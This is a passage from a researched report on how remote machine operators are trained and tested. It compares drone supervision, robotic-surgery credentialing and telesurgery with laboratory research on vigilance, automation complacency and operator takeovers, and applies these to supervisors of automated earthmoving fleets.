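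The length of shifts and breaks had no significant effect on workload. However, the basic model did not let the supervisor's performance decline during a shift, so this result does not show that long shifts are safe. Simulated lack of sleep had a negligible effect on delivery workload. In the fire scenario, tired supervisors took longer to complete their tasks, which seems more believable.

In the fire model, a supervisor was often overloaded with only four drones. The researchers thought this was too pessimistic, given their field experience. They did not model any unexpected events for this job, although a fault in one coordinated drone can disrupt the others. The result most relevant to a linked earthmoving fleet is therefore among the least reliable. ASSURE calls for tests with real drones and trained supervisors before anyone relies on the models.

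### Does passing a test mean safer flying?

Little evidence shows that drone training or testing predicts safe flying. Most participants in the experiments that ASSURE reviewed had neither a Part 107 certificate nor other flying experience, so the results cannot show whether certified people perform better. Very few studies measured collisions, lost drones or airspace violations. Many measured accuracy, and the most common measures were people's own ratings of workload, trust or awareness. None of the studies used real drones on missions like those that companies plan.

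Finding out from accidents alone whether a practical test makes pilots safer would take a great deal of flying. Suppose pilots with a practical test have one accident every 10,000 flight hours and pilots without one have twice as many. A study would need about 70 accidents across both groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, which means about 230,000 flight hours in each group. Companies that train their pilots better may also buy safer drones, so even a clear difference might not be due to the training.

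Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting less serious events. If these were 50 times as common as accidents, fewer than 5,000 hours per group might be enough. Under the proposed Part 108, companies would report their drones' flight hours to the FAA, along with unplanned landings, losses of control or communication, and some malfunctions. They would also record who worked on each flight and how those people had trained. If researchers could link the reports and records, they could compare different kinds of training, though companies that reported honestly might look worse than those that did not. Pilot Institute also wants voluntary reports to supplement the manufacturers' data, because they might reveal problems that nobody was required to report.

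Examiners could use simulators to test emergency skills without waiting for a real emergency. They could train two groups differently, then surprise both with a simulated lost link or failed motor six months later. How quickly each pilot responded, and whether the drone landed safely, would show how much they had retained. Part 107's online refresher can check that a pilot still knows the procedure, but it can't test whether the pilot can carry it out while three other drones need attention.

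## How surgeons qualify to operate with robots

Researchers have studied how surgeons learn to use robots much more closely than how people learn to supervise drones. Surgeons practise on simulators and models, often until they reach a measured standard, and then operate under supervision before a hospital lets them work alone. Construction companies and farms could copy parts of this system, although a surgeon's job is very different from watching a fleet of robots.

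Robotic surgery is a form of remote operation. The surgeon usually sits at a console in the operating room, looks at a three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the patient and moves hand controls. Mechanical arms beside the patient copy the movements with small instruments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates these devices, says in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* that they are not actually robots, because they cannot perform surgery without direct human control.

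### From an online course to the operating room

*A systematic review of comprehensive Robotic-assisted surgical (RAS) curricula* (Kieslich, Jardine and colleagues, 2025) compares 29 programmes that take surgeons from beginner to independent operator. Most follow a similar route, though they differ in detail.

| Step | Typical requirement | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Online teaching | Modules and a test | Device maker or training programme |
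| Simulator | A score of 75 to 90 per cent or more, or 10 to 40 hours | Training programme |
| Practice on models | Stitching and cutting on synthetic or animal tissue | Course trainers |
| Bedside assistance | About 10 operations | Supervising surgeon |
| Supervised operating | Often 20 operations, with the trainee doing at least half of each | Supervising surgeon |
| Credentialing | Proof of training and experience | Hospital |

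Trainees learn at the bedside to position the robot and connect its arms to the patient, which surgeons call docking. *Development of a platform-specific objective assessment tool* (2025) reports a survey in which all 54 respondents said bedside assistants must be competent at docking, and 91 per cent said surgeons must be. Trainees then move to the console and perform one part of an operation at a time, starting with the easier parts.

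The device maker mainly teaches surgeons how to use its equipment. Fifteen of the 29 programmes used industry material, such as the online modules, simulator exercises and introductory sessions of Intuitive Surgical, which makes the widely used da Vinci system. But Intuitive has no legal authority to make surgeons obtain a certificate before it sells the system to a hospital, according to *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery* (2026).

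The FDA checks that robot makers have adequate training programmes for new and experienced users. It does not supervise or accredit the training of physicians, and it expects hospitals to make sure that surgeons have the right training and credentials. It advises users to train on each model, because the controls and functions differ.

Credentialing is a hospital's decision to let a particular person do a given kind of work, and there is no universal standard for it. The Society of Urologic Robotic Surgeons recommends three to five operations under an experienced observer before a surgeon works alone, then 20 to 24 a year to keep the credential. In *A national cross-sectional analysis of stakeholder views regarding the practice and governance* (2025), 61 robotic surgeons most often chose 26 operations a year as the minimum for staying proficient. Both annual figures rest largely on professional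 opinion.

Surgeons can also earn their general qualification before their robotic credentials. According to *Robotic Surgical Training in the Northern Deanery* (2026), trainees in one English region can complete their specialist training in urological cancer surgery at level 3, one level below what they need to operate independently. They can then reach the required level through a fellowship or mentoring.

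Letting hospitals make the final decision on who qualifies has much the same advantages and drawbacks as the FAA's proposal to make drone companies responsible for their staff. One hospital may accept a surgeon whom another would require to train further, and a hospital that has just bought an expensive robot may be in a hurry to use it.

### Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery

Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) is a basic course intended for surgeons of every specialty. The Institute for Surgical Excellence, which managed its development, lists four modules in *Robotic Surgery*: an introduction to the systems, lectures, hand skills, and teamwork and communication. The American surgical society SAGES took over the course in 2025. A draft plan from SAGES includes an online exam and a technical test leading to a certificate in basic robotic surgery, and the society's robotics committee wants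 to link the course to credentialing standards.

The hand-skills module has six simulator tasks on a virtual dome. Deravi, Behrens and colleagues set standards for these tasks by testing five surgeons who had each done more than 250 robotic operations (*Training benchmarks for the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery virtual reality tasks*, 2026). Each surgeon warmed up once and then did every task twice. The team used the surgeons' average time, excluding outliers, as the time limit and their median score as the minimum score. Sixteen medical students then tried the tasks.

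| Task | Main skill | Time limit | Minimum score | Students' average time and median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring tower transfer | Moving the camera and turning the instruments | 92 s | 94 | 386 s, 1 |
| Knot tying | Handling thread | 81 s | 54 | 328 s, 5 |
| Railroad track | Stitching | 135 s | 95 | 476 s, 4 |
| Fourth arm cutting | Controlling several arms | 31 s | 100 | 90 s, 86 |
| Puzzle piece dissection | Cutting without damaging tissue | 300 s | 84 | 584 s, 74 |
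| Vessel energy dissection | Separating tissue and sealing vessels | 71 s | 98 | 148 s, 91 |

The low standard for knot tying comes from a fault in the simulation. The virtual thread kept slipping off the instrument, and four of the experts' ten attempts scored zero because the expert tore a tower off the dome. Some experts used tricks they would not use on a patient. A trainee who reached this standard might have learned to score well in the simulation rather than to tie a knot. SAGES is considering which tasks to redesign.

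A single success is also weak evidence of skill. Someone with a 20 per cent chance of meeting a standard on each attempt has a 67 per cent chance of meeting it at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵). Three students met both the time and score standards for a task on their first try. Deravi and colleagues therefore want trainees to repeat their success, as in an older keyhole surgery course that requires two successes in a row and then ten more.

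### The European urology fellowship

The European Association of Urology's robotic section, ERUS, trains surgeons to remove a cancerous prostate and tests whether they can perform the whole operation. Trainees study online, spend a week practising on simulators and models at the ORSI Academy in Belgium, and then join a host hospital for six months, where they perform progressively harder parts of the operation. To earn the certificate, they submit a video of a complete operation that they performed independently with their mentor present, and reviewers assess it without knowing who the surgeon is.

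In a pilot published in 2015, mentors judged eight of ten trainees able to perform the operation independently and safely. The programme has since struggled to repeat this. *Ten‐year update on the European Association of Urology Robotic Section (ERUS) fellowship* (Paciotti, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 42 of 126 fellows who enrolled from 2018 to 2023 earned the certificate. Another five earned it after the researchers let them submit videos late.

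The main obstacle was a lack of practice. Of the fellows who gave reasons for not finishing, 49 per cent had too little access to the console and 20 per cent needed more than six months. Another 20 per cent had trouble with the video or its submission, and 11 per cent blamed the pandemic. Some had performed a complete operation but had not recorded it. The completion rate therefore depends partly on the host hospitals and the paperwork, and the two-thirds of fellows who did not finish were not necessarily poor surgeons.

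In 2023 the programme added an online diary, in which trainees upload videos of each part of the operation. That year 11 of 21 trainees (52 per cent) finished, compared with 30 per cent in earlier years, though the difference could be due to chance. The diary may help because a mentor can see in the second month that a trainee has not yet done any stitching, while there is still time to arrange it.

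### Scoring a surgeon's performance

Simulators score performance automatically by measuring time and the distance the instruments travel, and by deducting points for errors such as collisions, excessive force or moving an instrument out of view. Every trainee is scored the same way, but the software measures only what its designers thought to include, and may weight those measures oddly. Deravi and colleagues set separate time limits because almost everyone earned full marks for time, however slowly they worked.

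Trained raters often use the Global Evaluative Assessment of Robotic Skills (GEARS) to score videos of surgeons operating or practising on models. As *What credentials are required for robotic‐assisted surgery in reconstructive and functional urology?* explains, GEARS covers depth perception, use of both hands, efficiency, autonomy, sensitivity to force and control of the robot. Raters score each skill from 1 to 5.

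GEARS separates experts from beginners better than it separates beginners from one another. In *Evaluating the evaluators* (2025), 48 surgeons submitted videos of gallbladder or hernia operations. Scores rose with the number of operations a surgeon had done, with correlations of 0.65 and 0.54. Among surgeons with fewer than 50 gallbladder operations, the correlation was only 0.14 and could easily be due to chance. Hospitals most need to assess these less experienced surgeons. However, the number of past operations is only a rough guide to skill, so GEARS may be measuring real differences that experience does not explain.

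Another method is to count defined errors, such as a torn stitch. In the multi-centre trial of FRS, pairs of raters agreed on 82 to 97 per cent of the marks on an error checklist but on only 40 to 67 per cent of the GEARS marks. This comparison makes the checklist look more reliable than it is, because two raters will mostly agree that nothing happened if errors are rare. Two people who each ticked one box in ten at random would agree 82 per cent of the time. Still, a trainee learns more from hearing that a stitch tore than from getting 3 out of 5 for efficiency.

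The robot can also record its own movements. *Fundamental kinematic indicators predict surgical expertise and clinical outcomes in robot-assisted surgery* (2026) analysed these recordings from 98 prostate operations by 16 surgeons. Construction machines already record their positions and control inputs, so a contractor could collect similar data on takeovers at little extra cost.

### Training to a measured standard

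Proficiency-based training ends when the learner reaches a measured standard, rather than after a set number of hours or cases as in an ordinary course. Its designers break a procedure into steps and define the errors that can occur in each. Experienced surgeons then perform the procedure, and their results set the standard. Trainees must practise with feedback until they meet that standard before they operate on patients.

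The written part of FRS works in the same way. In its multi-centre trial, experts answered an average of 39.4 out of 44 questions correctly, so the researchers set the pass mark at 39. Trainees who scored lower had to study again and retake the test. The pass mark, about 89 per cent, is much higher than the 70 per cent required of US drone pilots, though the two tests may differ in difficulty.

The raters have to qualify too. *Randomised trial on the economic impact of proficiency‐based progression* (Puliatti, Rodriguez Peñaranda and colleagues, 2026) describes how pairs of raters score the same video separately, then compare their marks and discuss the differences. They may assess trainees only after their agreement has stayed above 0.8 on several videos in a row. Most meet this standard in two or three videos. A driving examiner on a construction site could qualify this way in a day.

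### What the randomised trials found

Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues tested the course at 12 training centres in 2015 and 2016 (*Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, 2020). They randomly assigned 123 surgeons and trainees to four groups. Three groups did the FRS course, one on a physical dome and two on different simulators. People in the fourth took whatever course their centre already offered, usually all or part of Intuitive's. Before and after training, everyone tied knots, stitched, cut, dissected and sealed vessels on bird tissue with a real robot.

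Every group improved, with times falling by 32 to 40 per cent and errors by 47 to 55 per cent. But after training, the FRS groups were not significantly faster or more accurate than the group that took the existing courses. The study also had no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from taking the test a second time.

Satava and colleagues nevertheless concluded that FRS gave better results, because some subgroups did better when the analysis accounted for age, experience and other factors. For example, fellows (surgeons in advanced training) who used the physical dome made fewer errors than fellows in the comparison group. However, only four fellows in the dome group and two in the comparison group finished the trial. People also dropped out of the FRS groups more often (23 per cent, compared with 9 per cent in the comparison group), which would make FRS look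 better if the weakest learners left. The trial is reasonable evidence that structured practice works, but it does little to show that FRS works better than other courses.

Puliatti and colleagues report a clearer result from a trial of 47 medical students. The students learned to join a bladder and urethra, using a model made from chicken tissue. Three groups practised with trainers who scored their errors and explained them:

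- Students who studied online and had to pass a test before touching the robot needed an average of 3.0 hours of practice to reach the standard.
- Students who took the same online course without having to pass needed 3.4 hours.
- Students who attended lectures needed 6.0 hours.

All 35 students in these groups reached the standard. A fourth group prepared by reading papers and then practised with experienced surgeons, as in a traditional apprenticeship. They averaged 7.75 hours, and only seven of the 12 reached the standard within the time limit.

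The apprentices were at a disadvantage because only the other students had practised with the scoring system used in the trial. Proficiency-based training is partly meant to give that advantage, since students learn from the scoring system what to avoid, but the trial therefore does not show that the apprentices would have been worse at other tasks. The pass mark before practice saved only about 25 minutes on average. Good preparation and specific feedback probably did more.

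Developing the scoring system and online material cost €132,377, which makes the method expensive for small groups. With 12 trainees, it cost €14,139 per person, compared with €7,067 for the apprenticeship. Apart from the development cost, each trainee cost only €3,108, because they needed fewer days in the laboratory. The method therefore breaks even at:

132,377 / (7,067 − 3,108) ≈ 33 trainees

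Puliatti and colleagues put this point at 25, which does not match their own figures. With 500 trainees, the cost per trainee falls to €3,373, less than half that of the apprenticeship.

Trainees may not need a real robot for much of this practice. In *The development of tissue handling skills is sufficient and comparable after training* (2024), people did the FRS tasks on either a simulator or a real robot until they had scored at least 90 points twice on each task. The two groups then handled tissue about equally well on other tasks.

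*Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education* (2026) combined 30 randomised trials with 1,247 participants, covering more than robotic surgery. Simulation improved skill scores by 0.82 standard deviations, which puts the average trained person ahead of about 79 per cent of the comparison group. But training to a measured standard worked no better than repeating the exercises a fixed number of times, which casts doubt on whether the standard itself matters.

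This conflicts with an earlier meta-analysis, cited by Paciotti and colleagues, in which proficiency-based training reduced errors by about 60 per cent compared with conventional training. The choice of comparison may explain the difference, because a generous fixed number of repetitions will bring most people up to the standard anyway. Anthony Gallagher, who helped develop the method, co-authored the FRS trial, the chicken-tissue trial and the review of the European fellowship, so independent trials would be more convincing. Even if the average result is the same, a measured standard identifies the people who still need practice.

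### From better scores to better operations

Better performance on a model does not necessarily benefit patients. *From Thoracotomy to Robotic Platforms in Thoracic Surgery* (2026) explains that a simulator can look realistic, give consistent scores and separate experts from beginners without making anyone better in the operating room. Evidence is mixed on whether simulator scores predict later performance. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* (2025) describes one study in which simulator scores predicted how well surgeons stitched during prostate operations, and another in which scores on a different simulator did not predict results in pigs.

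Few studies have tested whether training improves operations on patients or their results. Only three of the 30 randomised trials in gynaecology did so. Satava and colleagues considered assessing surgeons in the operating room but decided against it for practical, ethical and financial reasons. None of the studies that Kieslich and colleagues reviewed was randomised, and none reported long-term results for patients. The *European Society of Coloproctology guideline on training in robotic colorectal surgery (2024)* makes no recommendation on whether proficiency-based training improves operations or patients' results, because there is too little evidence.

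The non-randomised studies are mildly encouraging. In one from Pittsburgh, six surgeons who had taken a hernia course operated faster than ten who had not, and their operations cost 20 per cent less. A typical surgeon without the course would have needed about 28 operations to become as fast as a typical course graduate was in their first. But surgeons who sign up for a course may already be more skilled or more careful. In several other programmes, supervised trainees took longer than their teachers but had similar complication rates, perhaps because the supervisors stepped in when necessary.

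If better training reduced complications from 10 to 8 per cent, a trial would need about 3,200 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if each surgeon treated many of them. The developers of a hernia course argue in *Reply to “Ensuring clinical translation of the Hernia ASCEND Hugo™ RAS training”* (2025) that they do not need to prove the general method again, though they agree that someone should check whether their own milestones predict patients' results. They seem to overestimate the support for the general method, since most of the evidence for it also comes from models.

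### When the patient is in another city

In telesurgery, the surgeon operates from another building, city or country. *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the first randomised trial of telesurgery, conducted at five Chinese hospitals. The researchers assigned 72 patients who needed prostate or kidney operations to a remote or a local surgeon. Every surgeon had done more than 500 robotic operations. The remote surgeons worked 1,000 to 2,800 kilometres from the patient, and signals took an average of 20 to 48 milliseconds to travel there and back.

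All 32 remote operations that took place succeeded without a local surgeon taking over. Of the 31 local operations, one counted as a failure because equipment crushed a cable before surgery and the patient had to wait three days. The researchers concluded that telesurgery was no less reliable than local surgery, within a margin of ten percentage points. That margin is wide for surgery, and even after 32 successes the true failure rate of telesurgery could be as high as about 9 per cent. The result also applies only to very experienced surgeons on dedicated lines.

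Delay is the most obvious new risk, and the usual limit is 200 milliseconds. *Safety and reliability of telesurgery in China* (2025) cites earlier research in which surgeons did not notice delays below this limit and performed just as well. *The Path to Global Equity in Surgical Care* (2025) reports operations between Asia and the Middle East with an average delay of 164 milliseconds over a round trip of 28,000 kilometres, so even intercontinental surgery can stay within the limit.

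Surgeons also need a plan for when the link fails. *Implementation and preliminary clinical application of a robotic thoracic telesurgery program* (2026) describes the rules at two Brazilian hospitals. These rules resemble later recommendations from the Society of Robotic Surgery and Japanese guidelines. Technicians at both ends monitor the connection. If the delay exceeds 200 milliseconds, or if anything goes wrong with the operation or the local console, experienced surgeons at the bedside take over. The two teams stay in constant contact, and patients give specific consent.

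The bedside team must be able to manage by themselves, possibly without any contact with the remote surgeon. *Pioneering telesurgery in gynecology* (2025) describes a European operation in which the sound was so poor at times that the teams spoke only when essential.

Most telesurgery reports provide little evidence about handovers because nothing went wrong during the operations. *Clinical application of robotic telesurgery in the Brazilian public health system* (2026), an exception, reports five operations, including a prostate removal in which the bedside surgeon took over under the agreed rules and finished the operation. The handover caused no complications, but a single case can't show how often handovers go wrong. Hospitals could learn more by cutting the link without warning during practice on a model and timing how long the bedside surgeon takes to gain control.

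### What machine operators could borrow

A contractor could use the surgeons' method to test takeovers. For example, experienced drivers could use a simulator to remotely back out a truck that has stopped in front of a rut. The contractor would record their times and errors, such as spinning the wheels, leaving the marked route or moving before checking the ground behind. Trainees would then practise until they matched the experienced drivers several times in a row.

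The simulated ground would have to behave like real ground. If virtual wheels gripped wet clay too well, trainees would learn habits that fail on site, just as the experts in the FRS tests found ways to tie knots that worked only in the simulator.

Small contractors should not develop such tests alone. If the scoring system and online material cost as much as in the chicken-tissue trial, a company with six trainees would pay about €22,000 per person for development. An industry association could spread the cost over hundreds of people, and each company could add details of its own machines. A shared test would also help local firms and inspectors, who now have little basis for judging whether a remote operator is ready.

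Supervised practice may be even harder to arrange for remote operators than for surgeons, because hospitals schedule operations in advance, while trucks get stuck unpredictably. If a fleet needs two takeovers per shift and the trainee handles one of them, the trainee needs 20 shifts to complete 20 supervised takeovers. With a more reliable fleet, this would take longer. The contractor would have to stage some faults or do most of the training on a simulator.

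Hospital credentialing is also a useful model because it approves a named person for a specific kind of work. A contractor could approve someone to watch rollers but not to take over trucks, and withdraw the approval after a long time without practice. But site managers would need clear minimum standards, or they might approve people simply because a shift was short-staffed.

The numerical limits on delay in telesurgery are less useful for construction. An excavator bucket moving at one metre a second travels 20 centimetres in 200 milliseconds, which could be enough to break a buried pipe. The same delay might not matter when the driver is loading loose soil. Contractors would have to find the acceptable delay for each task.

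Telesurgery requires a second qualified surgeon on site because a patient may bleed while waiting, so each operation needs more specialists. A building site does not need the same team, because a dump truck can usually stop and wait for a driver. The contractor does need to know in advance who will move the truck if it blocks a haul road.

The greatest difference between surgeons and fleet supervisors is that surgeons don't divide their attention between robots. A surgeon has one patient, is already at the controls when something goes wrong and knows what the instruments were doing a moment earlier. A fleet supervisor first has to find the right machine and make the others safe. None of the six FRS tasks tests this, so a person could meet every standard and still take over the wrong truck.

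A test for fleet supervisors could start with a single fault that stops several simulated machines, some with an alarm and some without. Examiners could measure how long a candidate takes to find the cause, whether the other machines are safe before the candidate takes over, and how many problems the candidate misses. Surgeons can base their pass mark on people who have done hundreds of operations. A pass mark for fleet supervisors would be difficult to set because very few people have supervised a linked earthmoving fleet for long, and even the best of them may miss too much.

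## Experiments on why supervisors miss failures

Even a well-trained supervisor with only a few machines can miss a failure. Attention declines during a long watch, people check a machine less once it has proved reliable, and people who have not been controlling a process are slow to understand it when it goes wrong. Psychologists have studied these problems mostly with simple laboratory tasks and simulated aircraft rather than with earthmoving machines.

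### Attention during a long watch

Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of long watches in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force. Volunteers watched a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and had to report the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour, then declined more slowly for the rest of a two-hour session.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of research, compares results from three laboratories where about 30 targets appeared each hour. In one, the share of targets people detected fell from about 85 to 75 per cent. In the other two, it fell from around 70 per cent to slightly more than half after 80 to 120 minutes.

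Researchers still disagree about the cause. A tired supervisor might get worse at telling a stuck truck from a waiting one, want more evidence before reporting a problem, or look away more often. The rate of needless reports helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a supervisor reports 80 per cent of stuck trucks at the start of a shift and wrongly reports 10 per cent of waiting ones, but an hour later catches only 65 per cent of the stuck trucks.

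If the supervisor has only become more cautious, needless reports should fall sharply. Signal detection theory measures the ability to tell the two kinds of truck apart as d′, the distance between them in standard deviations:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.10) = 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. If d′ stayed at 2.12 and detection was 65 per cent, the supervisor would wrongly report only about 4 per cent of waiting trucks. A supervisor who looked away about a fifth of the time would wrongly report 8 per cent. If the trucks had become harder to tell apart, the supervisor could still wrongly report 10 per cent.

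The reason supervisors miss failures affects the remedy, since a clearer display would do little for someone who isn't looking at it. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people became more cautious about reporting a target during a watch, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found that they became worse at spotting it. Some researchers proposed that caution dominates when events come slowly and poorer perception when they come quickly. But many of the experiments recorded few false reports, and according to the review, wandering attention can look like a mixture of the other two causes. For a fleet that rarely needs help, caution and inattention seem more likely problems than poorer perception.

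### Checking a reliable machine less

People can also miss failures because they are busy with another task and trust the machine to run without supervision. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this with a flight simulation. Volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

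After about 20 minutes of monitoring a system while also doing other tasks, people whose system had constant reliability caught far fewer of its misses. People whose only task was monitoring caught the misses very well, whatever the system's reliability. This contrast is the usual evidence for complacency, which here means checking automation too little. Complacency differs from the vigilance decrement, which appears even when people have nothing else to do.

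Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A supervisor who is driving one truck out of a rut is therefore especially likely to be complacent about the others.

The review links complacency to automation bias, in which people give too much weight to an automated system's output. They may overlook a problem because no alert appeared, or follow wrong advice. If the software identifies the wrong truck as the cause of a blockage, the supervisor may send a mechanic to that truck and leave the real fault unrepaired.

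Checking less is sometimes reasonable. If each check takes five seconds and one in 1,000 finds a fault, a supervisor spends about 83 minutes checking for every fault found. That time might do more good elsewhere. Whether a supervisor who checks less is complacent depends on how rare faults are and how serious a missed one would be, and the supervisor may not know either.

### Slow to understand, slow to correct

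After noticing a failure, a supervisor still has to respond to it. People who have been watching automation do a task often take longer to recover from its failure than people who have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

In one experiment, people did a navigation task with help from an expert system, which is software that makes decisions from stored rules. When the system failed, people with lower situation awareness took longer to decide what to do. Their awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Likely reasons for lower awareness include switching from active to passive thinking and getting less feedback from the task.

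*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* examined separately the parts of a task that a machine can take over. In normal conditions, people performed best when the automation carried out the actions. When the automation failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and improved situation awareness, but raised performance only slightly. When a person and a computer generated the options together, they did worse than either did alone.

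*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 87 studies and found a moderate positive link between situation awareness and task performance. With a moderate link, some people may still understand the situation but handle the controls badly, and others may recover by luck.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years before the complacency experiment, Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation makes the operator's job harder in a way designers tend to overlook. Designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, often with little support for doing them.

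The most important of these leftover jobs is taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, because an abnormal process calls for unusual actions, but has had less practice because the automation does the routine work. An operator who is out of practice may overcorrect, and then cannot tell whether the machine's odd response comes from the original fault or the correction.

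Operators also need to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge describes people in manually controlled plants who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for the process. Besides taking in the readings, they built up predictions and decisions that would help them later. A supervisor who has to act within seconds has no time to do this, even if every reading is on the screen.

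Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments to argue that nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor it. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

The computer is often used because it makes faster and better decisions than a person, so the supervisor cannot check each decision as it happens. A controller at Naruse can judge whether the fleet's progress looks reasonable but not whether every task was the best choice.

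Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A bulldozer with a slipping track might keep correcting its course, and the supervisor would see nothing wrong until it could correct no further. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor for unusual corrections as well as bad results.

The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little experience of failures. This would reduce the savings for a company that bought a driverless fleet to spend less on training.

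Bainbridge wrote about process plants and aircraft. Part of the argument is weaker for earthmoving, because a dump truck can usually stop, whereas a pilot has to keep the aircraft stable while working out what is wrong. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but shutting down a truck on a shared haul road is not always cheap.

### More automation, worse recovery?

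If Bainbridge is right, people should cope worse with failures the more a system does for them. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues found this pattern in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, as they explain in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020). They call it the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers ranked these from least to most automated, ranked the results from lowest to highest, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings matched. Tau is +1 if a result rises with every increase in automation, −1 if it always falls and 0 if there is no consistent trend.

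| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |

Tau gives the direction of a trend but not its size, so these figures don't measure how many extra seconds or errors result from more automation. Results also differed between experiments: of the 11 that measured awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved with more automation.

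The trade-off looked much steeper when a system went from analysing information to choosing what to do. On a dam, that is roughly the difference between software that reports a late bulldozer and software that also reschedules the rollers behind it. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the average tau for performance after a failure was −0.90, but only two of them appear to have measured it. The change is therefore a plausible place for a designer to be careful rather than a firm boundary.

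Most participants were students, and a later experiment with professionals got different results. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out procedures in a full-scale control room simulator, either by hand or with increasing help from a computer. The crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the researchers found neither the expected fall in workload nor the expected harm when something failed.

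Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant failed to close, but the computer that guided the crews kept working. Good computer guidance may well help a supervisor handle a broken valve, but the experiment does not show what happens when the guidance itself is wrong. The awareness test asked crews which readings mattered, not what those readings were at the time. Each condition also had only eight crews, and the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation did leave them further out of the loop.

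The objection about the valve is convincing, but the nuclear experiment is still a reason to be cautious about applying results from students directly to people who know their plant. Wickens and colleagues themselves consider it an open question how far the effect holds in real work.

The same distinction matters when a contractor tests a fleet. If a truck is stuck and the software reports it correctly, the test measures how well the supervisor and software work together. To find out what happens when the supervisor has relied too much on the software, the contractor needs to include a truck that is stuck while the screen shows it moving.

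### Taking over from a distance

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a simulator study of partly automated driving at Macquarie University. Drivers using automation overestimated their situation awareness and their readiness to respond, and recognised hazards more slowly than people who were driving by hand. The problem could be worse for a remote supervisor, who, unlike a driver in the car, cannot feel a wheel slip or hear an engine labour, though a slow machine in a closed zone leaves more time to recover.

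In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in earliest. They said they relied mostly on obvious signs, such as a robot that had stopped near a wall. One participant with moderate experience said they waited 10 to 20 seconds because the robot sometimes freed itself in that time. More experienced operators said they also looked for inefficient movement.

The simulation ended as soon as a participant placed a waypoint. The experiment therefore measured when people stepped in and where they sent the robot, but not how well they would have driven it or how long they would have needed to get used to the controls.

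Li, Wickens and colleagues studied a task closer to remote driving, in which people controlled a simulated robotic arm during routine work and when something unusual happened. In the 2014 meta-analysis, their experiment showed some of the clearest benefits of automation for routine performance and workload, but also the clearest loss of awareness. An operator could find such a system pleasant to use every day and still be poorly prepared to take over from it.

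Video delay matters more once a supervisor starts driving than while they are diagnosing the problem. Half a second of delay adds little to a 20-second diagnosis, but a truck being driven at 10 kilometres an hour travels 1.4 metres in that half-second. A test that times only the decision to take over would therefore miss most of the harm from the delay.

Switching between machines adds delay, and Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski cite earlier research suggesting that it can also reduce awareness and make people more likely to leave critical tasks unfinished. So a realistic takeover test should begin while the candidate is attending to a different machine.

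### Breaks, feedback and shift length

*The vigilance decrement* reports that Mackworth found a half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance. Urging people to pay attention had no effect, so reminding control-room staff to stay alert probably does not help.

Two supervisors could alternate every half hour, but Bainbridge's account of shift changes suggests that the incoming person would need time to get a feel for the fleet. If that took 15 minutes, they would be fully prepared for only half of each turn. The supervisors would have to overlap, which requires more staff time, or take longer turns and accept some loss of attention.

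Very short breaks might avoid this. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, detection and reaction speed declined much less in people who got a 30-second interruption every five minutes. These breaks take up about 9 per cent of the time, and a supervisor who stays in the room should not forget where the trucks are. A colleague or a reliable alarm would have to cover the breaks.

These experiments cannot show how long a shift should be, because most lasted between 40 minutes and two hours. They did not directly test whether supervisors perform much worse in the tenth hour than in the seventh. They do suggest that limiting shift length is not enough, because attention can decline within the first hour.

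### Alarms that help and alarms that people ignore

If people cannot watch for rare faults, they must rely largely on alarms, but alarms are unreliable when faults are rare. Suppose a system checks a fleet's machines 1,000 times and a real fault is present in one check. If the system catches that fault but wrongly sounds an alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks, the supervisor gets about 11 alarms, only one of which is real.

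People who learn that ten in 11 alarms are false have good reason to respond slowly or not at all. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would make about half the alarms real. But with the same sensors, this usually means raising the alarm threshold, so the system misses more faults.

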